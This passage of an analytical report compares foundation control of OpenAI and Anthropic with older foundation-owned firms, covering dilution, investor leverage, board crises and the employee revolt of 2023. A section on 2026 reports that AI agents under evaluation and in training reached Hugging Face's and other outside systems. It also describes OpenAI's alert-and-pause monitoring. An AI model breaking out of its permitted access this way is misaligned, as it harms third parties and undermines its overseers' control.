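| Stage | Share if all promised money counts | Share without Amazon's $35 billion |
|---|---|---|
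| Restructuring, October 2025 | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| After the March 2026 round | 22.3% | 23.2% |
| After $15 billion in November 2026 | 22.0% | 23.0% |
| If the November round reaches $20 billion | 21.9% | 22.9% |

The right-hand column is probably closer to the current position, because the same calculation takes Microsoft from 27% to 24.1%, and its reported stake in September was 24%. The two figures cannot match exactly, because Microsoft put an undisclosed amount into the March round and stock given to employees slightly dilutes every shareholder. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* also gives a higher starting value of $840 billion, which counts shares that options and similar rights could create. With that starting value, the March round would have left the Foundation with 22.7%.

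To stay at 26%, the Foundation would have had to buy 26% of the stock sold in each round. It would have spent about $31.7 billion in March and $3.9 billion in November, or nearly $36 billion in total. Without Amazon's conditional money, the total would still have been $26.5 billion.

The Foundation had far less cash than that, starting 2025 with about $14 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that an initiative for community organisations led to $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits that year, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the year's grants at about $41 million. Keeping its percentage would have cost the Foundation roughly 870 times as much as those grants. It could not have turned to donors either, since it received $4,433 in contributions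 in 2024, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

The Foundation has more to spend now. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* reports that it approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months before December 2026. But nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, and selling that stock to buy more of it would not increase its stake. Novo Holdings could spend $16.5 billion on Catalent because it has investments outside Novo Nordisk and has collected dividends for decades.

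Dilution has not made the Foundation poorer. At the November 2026 price, a stake of 22–23% would be worth around $280–290 billion, about twice the value of its equity at the end of 2025, before counting the warrant. A charity that cared only about money for grants should welcome a smaller share that is worth more. But the price is based on what a few investors paid for about 1% of the company, and the Foundation might not get it for a large block of stock.

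Grants could also shrink the Foundation's stake. The Foundation has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, with no deadline. If it raised all of that by selling stock at the November price, it would give up another 2% of the company, more than it will lose in the November round.

### Votes that survive dilution

The fall in the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 23% hardly affects its formal power, because its Class N shares would let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group even if it owned only 5% of the company.

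The older companies' special shares work differently but also let a company issue many new shares without its foundation losing control. At Hershey, the trust's shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one, so the trust has a majority of the votes as long as it owns more than one-eleventh of the equity, or about 9%. If the trust started with 28%, Hershey could roughly triple its number of shares by selling ordinary ones to outsiders before the trust lost its majority, and it has never come close to needing to do so.

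At OpenAI, dilution does slowly weaken a secondary safeguard, the Foundation's protection against the two-thirds vote by which shareholders can remove directors. To reach two-thirds without the Foundation, the other shareholders needed about 90% of the remaining stock when the Foundation had 26%. They need about 87% if it has 23%, and would need 74% if it had 10%. Anthropic's trust owns no equity that new stock could dilute, and the company's founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from a single special share.

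The Danish brewer Carlsberg has tested this kind of protection. The charter of its owner, the Carlsberg Foundation, long required the foundation to hold a majority of the company's shares, which limited how much stock Carlsberg could sell. In 2007 the foundation changed the rule so that it had to keep only a quarter of the equity, as long as it had at least 51% of the votes. The next year Carlsberg joined the Dutch brewer Heineken in buying Scottish & Newcastle, a British rival, and sold about 30.5 billion kroner of new stock (a little over $6 billion at the time) to help pay for its part.

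The sale doubled the number of Carlsberg shares. If the foundation had bought none, its stake would have fallen from just over half to about a quarter, the new minimum. It bought some and held about 30% of the equity after the sale. It still had roughly three-quarters of the votes, because each new share carried a tenth of the votes of one of its old shares. Carlsberg is therefore a precedent for a foundation keeping control while outsiders pay for a large expansion.

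Carlsberg's example is less reassuring about the rules that protect a foundation's stake. The foundation's own board relaxed the majority requirement when it got in the way of a deal the company wanted. Carlsberg also needed the money only once, to buy established, profitable breweries. Lenders and shareholders could value those breweries far more easily than anyone can value a model that OpenAI has yet to train.

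ZF Friedrichshafen, a German maker of car parts, raised money by borrowing instead of selling shares. The Zeppelin Foundation, which the city of Friedrichshafen runs, owns about 94% of the company, and a smaller foundation owns the rest. ZF bought the American parts maker TRW in 2015 for about $12.4 billion and the brake maker Wabco in 2020 for more than $7 billion, largely with debt. Borrowing let the foundations keep all their votes but exposed ZF to its lenders. By the end of 2024 ZF had more than €10 billion in net debt, had lost about €1 billion that year, and planned to cut up to 14,000 jobs in Germany. A slump in the car industry caused much of the trouble, but interest on the debt left ZF less able to absorb it.

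### What investors can demand without votes

If a company cannot cover next year's bills from its own income, anyone who might fund its next round has some influence over the directors its foundation appointed, even an investor with no votes. This influence is strongest when money arrives in stages or on conditions.

In March 2025, SoftBank and other investors made part of their funding for OpenAI conditional on a change to its disputed corporate structure. The round was worth $40 billion, with $10 billion to be paid at first and the rest by the end of the year. Investors could withhold up to $10 billion, a quarter of the round, if OpenAI had not restructured into a for-profit company by 31 December, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record*.

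OpenAI completed its restructuring two months before the deadline. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors but lost its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. We can't know how much the clause contributed, since OpenAI had wanted to change its structure before it signed the deal, and the attorneys general won concessions in the other direction. But the timing fits a general worry that a foundation could keep every vote and still come under pressure to give up something else that matters to its mission.

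SoftBank has remained hard to replace. It invested another $30 billion in OpenAI in three installments during 2026, the last on 1 October. Arab48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026) puts its total investment at $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%. While installments remain unpaid, a company has a reason to keep its investor content. The investor's leverage depends on the contract, which might not allow SoftBank to withdraw over a safety decision it dislikes.

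Amazon's conditions bear more directly on OpenAI's mission. The Straits Times reports that Amazon's $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. If the board thought it wise to postpone both, it would also delay a sum larger than OpenAI's total spending in 2025.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but Sam Altman later said the company would wait until it could make "confident safety decisions", as Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* reports. A listing is now expected in 2027 at the earliest.

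The delay sent OpenAI back to private investors, from whom it first sought $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion (some accounts say $1.5 trillion). It cut its target as AI stocks fell, according to the Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. The first $11 billion arrived on 6 November, and the whole round was expected to reach at most $20 billion. OpenAI had extended the round, and it was still open at the start of December, according to a Financial Times report cited in Pritchard (2026), *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* found no written statement from OpenAI about the round, so all these figures come from people who spoke to reporters.

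The $15 billion raised by mid-November would cover about four months of operating losses at the third quarter's rate. OpenAI also has an undisclosed amount left from March, so it is not necessarily about to run out of money. Still, the round shows that a company valued at more than a trillion dollars can struggle to raise less than 2% of its value.

The lower valuation barely changes the Foundation's percentage. If OpenAI had raised $20 billion at $1.4 trillion instead of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation would have kept about 0.04 percentage points more. A failed round would be far more serious, because the directors would have to cut spending quickly or accept whatever terms they could get.

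This episode can also be read as support for foundation control. If Altman's explanation is complete, OpenAI gave up easier access to money for safety, and investors still funded it. But the falling market also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered. There is also no evidence that investors lowered their offers because of the Foundation's powers. The reports attribute the lower offers to the cost of data centres and the risk of new obstacles to building them after the American midterm elections.

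### When a developer can pay its own way

Anthropic's finances are the best reason to think this dependence could be temporary. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. He puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

The cost of serving customers supports the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, which left about 85 cents of each dollar. After partner fees and marketing, it had 66 cents left, up from 2 cents a year earlier. Most of its computing spending went on research, training and its own use of its models, and the company could in principle cut that spending if investors stopped funding it.

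Going public then raised a great deal of money with little dilution. The shares sold in the offering were about 5.8% of the equity, according to Anews, whereas Carlsberg's share count doubled. Stock-market investors also pay in full at once, so they cannot withhold a second instalment if they dislike a decision. They can sell their shares, and a lower price would mean the company had to sell more stock to raise the same amount next time. Anthropic argues that the listing could leave it freer to choose its equipment and sources of finance, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

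Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including unused bank credit, and raised about $117.6 billion before fees in November, for a total of about $264 billion. It has to pay roughly $450 billion under its computing contracts by the end of 2030. By a rough calculation, its income or new investors must therefore supply the remaining $186 billion, about $44 billion a year, in addition to covering salaries and other costs.

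Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). If sales keep growing and margins hold, the company could eventually pay for its growth much as Novo Nordisk does. Its trustees would then have far less reason to worry about what the next investor wants.

Margins are the weak point in this forecast. Observer reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of 3% of revenue in the third quarter, although Mowshowitz cites an adjusted margin of 11%. Anthropic also earned less revenue per dollar of computing power than in the previous quarter. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) carries a New York Times report predicting that the company will burn billions of dollars in its first years as a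 public company. Mowshowitz, who is more optimistic about Anthropic's finances, thinks it will need more computing power than it has ordered.

Some of Anthropic's financing would become more expensive if its revenue fell short. The company may issue up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom to cover lease payments. UA.News reports that the interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, and that Broadcom could then convert the notes into stock at 85% of the market price. Every $85 million of debt would become stock worth $100 million, diluting the other shareholders.

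The fixed contracts create a similar problem for a board that wants to slow down. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure. If the company held back a model for a year, it would lose sales but could not cancel most of its computing bills. Anthropic warned investors about its agreement with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

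Anthropic could get through such a year, because it has $264 billion available and only about a quarter of that, $70.7 billion, is due by September 2027. A second or third year would be harder, because annual payments rise towards the end of the decade. OpenAI would face the same choice with larger losses and no access to the stock market.

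## How fast did board crises move at these companies and at OpenAI?

A fight over who should run a company can end in days, perhaps before a foundation's board or the state officials who supervise the foundation can do anything useful, whereas a company that is running out of money usually has months to find more. Hershey, Novo Nordisk and OpenAI have all been through such fights over control.

### Hershey's abandoned sale, 2002

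The plan to sell Hershey lasted 54 days after it became public. The legal scholars Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, reconstruct the dispute from newspapers and court papers. According to press reports they cite, the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had urged the trustees in December 2001 to diversify the trust's investments, but did not recommend selling the company. On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal revealed that the trustees planned to sell their controlling stake. Hershey's chief executive told employees about the plan the same morning and said publicly that he disagreed with it.

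The opposition then grew quickly:

- 29 July: the school's alumni association asked Fisher to remove the trust's leaders.
- 31 July: six former trustees opposed the sale in public. So did Fisher, who was running for governor, and his Democratic opponent.
- 2 August: opponents held a public rally.
- 7 August: after meeting Fisher the day before, the trustees talked all day and decided to continue.
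- 12 August: Fisher asked the local court that oversees the trust to make any sale subject to its approval.
- 23 August: he asked the court to block a sale in the meantime.
- 4 September: the judge did so, a day after the hearing.
- 17 September: the trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid.
- 18 September: an appeals court upheld the judge's order, four to one.
- 14 November: Fisher announced that ten trustees would leave.

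The court took only 12 days to grant the injunction that Fisher requested on 23 August. The judge relied on a former Hershey chief executive's testimony that a buyer would cut jobs and might start with the oldest factory. The judge also found that the school did not need the money, because the trust's income had always covered its costs.

The trustees argued that a charitable trust benefits the public only through its stated purpose, which here was the school. Fisher replied that the public at large was the real beneficiary, so the trustees could not help the school by harming the town.

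The Hershey trustees gave up hours before the ruling on their appeal, although legal experts quoted in the press had expected them to win. Their chairman had received death threats and had an armed guard at his home. The trustees also turned down a $12.5 billion bid from the chewing-gum maker Wrigley, which had promised to keep the local factories open. The bid was worth about $89 a share, and Hershey's shares had traded at $62.50 before the news. Kurie thinks a sale to Wrigley would almost certainly have led to relocation or job cuts. Nobody can now test Wrigley's promise, but Hershey announced layoffs of its own in 2007.

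Within two months, Pennsylvania made another such attempt much harder. A law of 6 November 2002 lets the attorney general review any sale and requires the trustees to notify the company's employees in the state. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary to keep the company viable and to protect the trust's assets or purpose.

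### What investors thought of the reversal

Klick and Sitkoff used Hershey's share price to estimate what the intervention cost. Their method, called an event study, compares a stock's movement on the day of some news with the movement that its past behaviour would predict. They first measured how Hershey's daily returns had followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the previous 100 trading days. This gave them a formula:

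expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is Hershey's average return on a day when the market is flat, and *b* measures how strongly its shares respond to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. On 25 July Hershey's shares rose by 25.3%, against an expected fall of 0.2%, so the abnormal return was 25.5%. It was −4.7% on the day of the injunction and nearly −12% on the day after the trustees gave up.

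Such large movements are very unlikely to be chance. Klick and Sitkoff also ran the calculation for 600 randomly chosen days. The first and last movements still stood out clearly, but the fall after the injunction no longer met the usual standard of significance. Three of Hershey's rivals also rose unusually on 25 July, which suggests other news was lifting food companies' shares. After adjusting for those rivals, Hershey's abnormal return was still 22.6%.

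Klick and Sitkoff use the first figure to calculate that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth, including $850 million belonging to the trust. These amounts look too high because the calculation applies the 25.5% to the company's value at the close on 25 July, when the price had already risen. The same percentage of the previous day's value is about $2.2 billion, and the trust's portion would be about $680 million.

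Klick and Sitkoff's interpretation of the gain is also open to question. They treat it as evidence that the trustees had managed their stake badly, since good trustees would already have made the company worth that much. As an example, they cite Milton Hershey's successor, who rationed chocolate and stockpiled cocoa beans after the Second World War because he feared for the school's income, even though demand was booming. But shares in most companies jump on news of a sale, because buyers usually pay well above the market price for control. Klick and Sitkoff accept that a buyer's overpayment could explain part of the rise. Their estimate also leaves out whatever the town would have lost from a sale.

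Klick and Sitkoff's criticism of the attorney general is more convincing. Fisher's office had pressed the trustees to diversify, and his lawyers conceded in court that the trust was imprudently dependent on one stock. During his election campaign, he ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 jobs at Hershey, but he lost by almost ten percentage points. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that an elected attorney general gains little from watching charities until voters care about one, and may then follow the voters instead of the charity's purpose. They caution that this is a single case.

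Kurie, who approves of Pennsylvania's intervention, notes that the state acted only after sustained public pressure. California and Delaware, which oversee OpenAI's Foundation, also elect their attorneys general. By Kurie's account, OpenAI hinted during its restructuring talks that it might leave California if the state's oversight became too heavy. A threat to jobs and tax revenue would probably get the same quick response as in Pennsylvania. Local voters seem less likely to organise over the training of an unreleased model.

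### Mondelez and the trust, 2016

The next attempt to buy Hershey lasted about as long. On 30 June 2016, Hershey's board rejected a $23 billion offer from the snack maker Mondelez. Hershey's shares rose about 17% that day, although the trustees had not put the company up for sale as they had in 2002. This supports the simpler explanation of the 2002 jump.

Meanwhile the trust was in a separate dispute with the attorney general's office, which had demanded earlier in the year that several trustees leave. The office objected to their pay, conflicts of interest and length of service. The two sides settled in late July. The trust accepted a ten-year limit on trustees' service and limits on their pay, and several trustees agreed to leave.

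Mondelez dropped its bid on 29 August, 60 days after the rejection, and Hershey's shares fell by about a tenth. Press reports at the time said Hershey wanted a higher price and the trust could not consider a deal until its new board was in place the following year. If so, a reform meant to make the trust a better owner also left it unable to answer a bidder for months. The delay did little damage because a chocolate company could keep selling the same products while its owner reorganised.

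### Novo Nordisk's new board, 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has enough votes to elect the company's board by itself, so it did not need a court or a politician. It began preparing months before the public break. In May 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chief executive would leave, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, joined the board as an observer. A new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, took over in August and began trying to revive sales of Wegovy.

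The company's directors then proposed adding a few people with new skills and keeping most of the existing board. The foundation wanted a bigger change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk’s Board of Directors*, and the two sides could not agree. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six independent directors would leave. A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2025) described a boardroom dispute over the pace of change.

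Shareholders met 24 days later, on 14 November, and elected Sørensen as chair (Novo Nordisk, 2025). Danish law requires at least three weeks' notice of such a meeting, so the foundation moved almost as fast as it could. Five of the twelve directors stayed. Deccan Herald identifies them as Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's investment company, and four directors elected by employees.

The foundation was well informed because Kutay already sat on the board and Sørensen had been attending its meetings since May. It also had a replacement ready for every important post. The company kept making and selling drugs throughout.

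But to move this fast, the foundation gave up some of its separation from the company. BioSpace reports that Sørensen now chairs both boards, and Hansmann and Thomsen found more separation between the two boards in companies that performed better. The dispute was also about how quickly to improve the business, so other investors had good reason to want the same result as the foundation. A foundation that tried to hold back a profitable product could not count on their support.

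### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

Four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. The other two members were Altman himself and Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair.

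At noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. The directors also removed Brockman as chair. OpenAI announced both decisions within half an hour, and Microsoft, its largest investor, learned of them only shortly before the public did. In the announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with it but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening.

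On Saturday, investors and senior managers pressed for an explanation and for Altman's return. The chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. Meanwhile, the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever described that conversation in an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

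On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and late that night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman.

On Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow them. Sutskever signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part in the firing.

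Late on Tuesday, 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on from the old board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) presents the crisis as a warning that the bodies overseeing AI companies may have less power than they seem to.

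The directors had gathered more evidence than their short announcement suggested. Sutskever testified that he had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, but most of its screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He had kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would make the evidence disappear. Looking back, he thought an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

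An outside law firm later reviewed the firing for OpenAI and made a similar criticism. According to the company's summary, the board acted within its authority but on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond.

It is still disputed whether safety drove the board's decision to fire Altman. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed the mission required it. The law firm that reviewed the firing attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. The two explanations overlap, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them about it, and Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

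Fried and Reiter compare the outcome with Ben & Jerry's because the firing nearly wiped out the company and its investors, and the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety, including Sutskever, eventually left to start possible competitors. But some of them might have left even if the board had never acted.

### Were the boards too slow?

| Episode | Time to outcome | Who could intervene | Did business continue? | What the board knew |
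|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey, 2002 | 54 days from news of the sale to its abandonment; 112 to the announcement of new trustees | Attorney general and courts | Yes | Investment advice and firm bids |
| Hershey, 2016 | 60 days from rejection of the bid to its withdrawal | Hershey's board, the trust and the attorney general | Yes | A priced offer, but the trust's own board was changing |
| Novo Nordisk, 2025 | 24 days from announcement to new board | The foundation, which could outvote everyone else | Yes | Months of direct access to the company |
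| OpenAI, 2023 | 4 days from firing to agreed return | Employees, Microsoft and other investors | Yes, but it came close to collapse | A long memo, much of it from one executive, and no reply from Altman |

These dates do not support the claim that foundation boards are too slow. OpenAI's board moved fastest but lost nearly everything it wanted within the week, while Novo Nordisk's foundation took several weeks and got the board it asked for. Preparation and support explain these different outcomes better than speed does.

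The Novo Nordisk Foundation could spend weeks arguing with the directors because nobody could outvote it and no large group was ready to leave. It also knew who would take over. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman too, but it told almost nobody in advance. Murati learned of the plan only the night before, and within days she was supporting Altman's return.

The OpenAI directors might have done better if they had first hired lawyers to investigate, recruited a successor and prepared an explanation that employees might accept. But each of those steps would have increased the chance that Altman found out and rallied his supporters before the vote. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The board may therefore have acted quickly because it expected little support.

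No court ruled on Altman's firing, and no attorney general publicly stepped in before he returned. The judge in the Hershey case took 12 days to answer Fisher's request, which was quick for a court but three times as long as OpenAI's crisis. The 21 days' notice that OpenAI must now give the attorneys general would not have helped, because it covers changes to the Foundation's rights, not the dismissal of a chief executive.

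A faster court might not have solved the problem at OpenAI. An injunction could stop the sale of Hershey because its factories would keep running until a full hearing. A judge could have ordered OpenAI to keep or restore its chief executive for a few weeks, but could not have ordered the employees to stay.

### When the crisis is inside the computers

In 2026 OpenAI faced emergencies that began with its models. The first came on 11–13 July, when agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) being run in an evaluation reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI had taken less time than that to fire and reinstate Altman in 2023.

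OpenAI then stopped its most advanced models from doing some kinds of research work, including any that could run code. It restored a more limited version of that access and reviewed the other uses one by one. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. Critical is the highest risk level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous models. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and quoted a White House official who said the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

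The largest interruption became public on 18 August. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its biggest planned training run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It started that run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met the critical threshold. Customers began receiving the model two days later, with restrictions on its cyber capabilities.

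In another incident on 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside system. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites. News that OpenAI would also delay its next model came on 28 September. OpenAI announced the wider pause within five days of the new incident, compared with roughly a month between the July discovery and the announcement of the August pause.

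No board could supervise such incidents minute by minute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert suggests a serious breach, the safety, security and research teams must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

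A board has more opportunity to act when decisions take days or weeks. Stokel-Walker explains that under the Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether it is safe to release. The Foundation's safety committee, which can overrule that decision, would have had time during the August pause to meet and decide what evidence it needed before training restarted.

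OpenAI's managers presented the August decisions to the public. Altman said the company had paused training because its models were improving so quickly, in a statement reported by EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed journalists. It is unclear from the statement or the briefing whether the Foundation or its committee had asked for the pause, approved it or only heard about it.

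Toner, who had voted to fire Altman, called the September delay a good decision in an NPR interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She also questioned whether companies with a competitor close behind could be trusted to weigh the risks as the public would want. Altman publicly supported the August pause, which made it a much easier case than the one the Foundation's powers are meant for, where its directors want to stop and the chief executive does not.

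## Why could OpenAI's employees reverse their board's decision?

Almost none of OpenAI's employees had a say in Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023, but they got him reinstated about four days later. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned.

The directors could have replaced a few dozen people, but not nine-tenths of the staff, who knew how to train the next model and keep ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, running for its customers. If everyone had left, OpenAI would still have owned its name, contracts and existing models. But AI models go out of date quickly, and with nobody to build new ones, the company would soon have fallen behind its rivals.

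### Somewhere to go

The employees' threat to resign was believable because they could afford to leave. Microsoft had already hired Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and the employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, then said publicly that the company would match their pay. California law also helped by voiding most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

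Microsoft's offer also would have kept the team together, whereas separate offers from a dozen companies would have protected people's salaries but broken up the team. An engineer who resigns alone loses her colleagues and her project, and may find that nobody followed her. If she expects 700 others to go to the same place and work for the same managers, she can carry on much as before. The new group would not have started from nothing, because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology.

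We don't know how many employees would have left. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many had not wanted to work at Microsoft. But the directors could not safely test the threat, since even a partial walkout might have ruined the company.

### The share sale

OpenAI paid its staff partly in claims on its future profits, which worked much like shares. Employees could not sell them on a stock exchange and had to wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors. When the board fired Altman, OpenAI was preparing such a sale, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a reported valuation of about $86 billion.

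The sale went ahead after Altman returned. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that the sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The valuation had nearly tripled, which is a gain of about 176%, not the nearly 300% given in the chapter. An employee whose stake was worth $1 million at the earlier price would have had about $2.8 million.

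While Altman was out, employees risked losing the money they could make from their stock. The editors report that investors were pulling out of deals to buy that stock and considering marking down OpenAI's equity to zero.

The share sale helps explain why the employees demanded Altman's return instead of leaving. Microsoft could match their salaries, but a mass departure would have destroyed most of the value of the stock they already held. If there had been no sale, some of them might have moved to Microsoft without caring much what happened to OpenAI. The sale gave them a strong reason to want Altman back, but they would have had much less power to insist on his return without Microsoft's job offer.

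### Other reasons to sign

The influence of the money is hard to measure because employees had other reasons to sign. Many liked or trusted Altman, who had hired a large part of the staff. Over the weekend, dozens of them posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media.

The employees also had good reason to distrust the board. The directors never gave them an example of Altman's alleged lack of candour. In their letter, the employees complained that the directors had told senior managers that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. That might be a defensible reading of a charter that puts humanity ahead of investors, but an employee who heard it during a crisis would probably conclude that the board did not know what it was doing. Someone who cared only about safety could also have signed, reasoning that if OpenAI collapsed, its researchers would move to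 a company that no nonprofit controlled.

Some people signed under pressure. Business Insider reported that long-serving employees, who had the most stock, drafted the letter and began calling colleagues late Sunday night to ask them to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in a 2024 interview that employees had heard the only choices were Altman's return or the end of the company, and that some feared he would retaliate if they opposed him. Toner was a party to the dispute, so her account warrants some caution. Still, once several hundred people had signed, anyone who refused would have stood out.

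### Employees as "superstakeholders"

The Harvard editors think OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Their argument starts from "amoral drift", a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use for public companies gradually giving up their social commitments.

Suppose a company avoids polluting a river even though polluting would be profitable. A bidder who plans to pollute could offer shareholders a high price. Each small shareholder would know that her own decision hardly affects the outcome, so she would not feel responsible and would sell. The directors expect this, so they start polluting first to keep the share price high and the bidder away.

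Hart and Zingales suggest several defences, including special voting shares and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues in reply that shareholders were not the main danger at a private AI company. It uses "superstakeholder" for an employee or supplier who has a large stake in future profits and whose work or equipment the company cannot do without. An ordinary investor can vote or sue, but a superstakeholder can also stop the company from functioning.

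Stock also changes what employees want, according to the editors. People on a fixed salary usually prefer a stable employer, because they may be laid off if a gamble fails but gain little if it succeeds. Stock gives them a share of the gain. AI researchers also worry less about layoffs because other companies are eager to hire them. The editors suspect, though they say they "can only speculate", that OpenAI's board did not foresee how its staff and Microsoft would react, since it had no shareholders of its own and was far from the daily work.

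Their account explains the employees' power better than their motives. It fits the fact that long-serving staff helped draft the letter, since they had the most to lose. But more than nine in ten employees signed, and if money were the only motive, recent recruits with little stock should have been much less willing to do so. Loyalty, distrust and pressure all help explain why so many signed. Ilya Sutskever's signature is also hard to explain by money alone, since he already owned stock when he voted to fire Altman three days earlier.

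Owning stock does not always determine what employees do, either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in how it would handle advanced AI, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose stock worth about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said it would not take the stock back. At Google, where many employees also receive stock, thousands signed a 2018 petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. But the contract was small for Google, so employees risked little of their own wealth by opposing it.

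A board's options depend on why employees revolted. If the reason was their stock, a company could change how it pays them. The editors consider awards that give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over several years, usually three, and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that had drifted from the mission could set easy targets. The worst harms might also appear long after three years. A company could instead pay staff in cash raised from special bonds. One kind would need no repayment if the company met its social goals, and another would turn into stock, at the other owners' expense, if the founders abandoned the mission. The editors doubt that enough investors would buy such bonds to pay for advanced AI.

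If distrust caused the revolt, better pay rules would have changed little. The board would have needed to explain itself to the staff.

### Votes and strikes at the older companies

Employees at the older foundation-owned companies also have power, but most of it works through votes and strikes.

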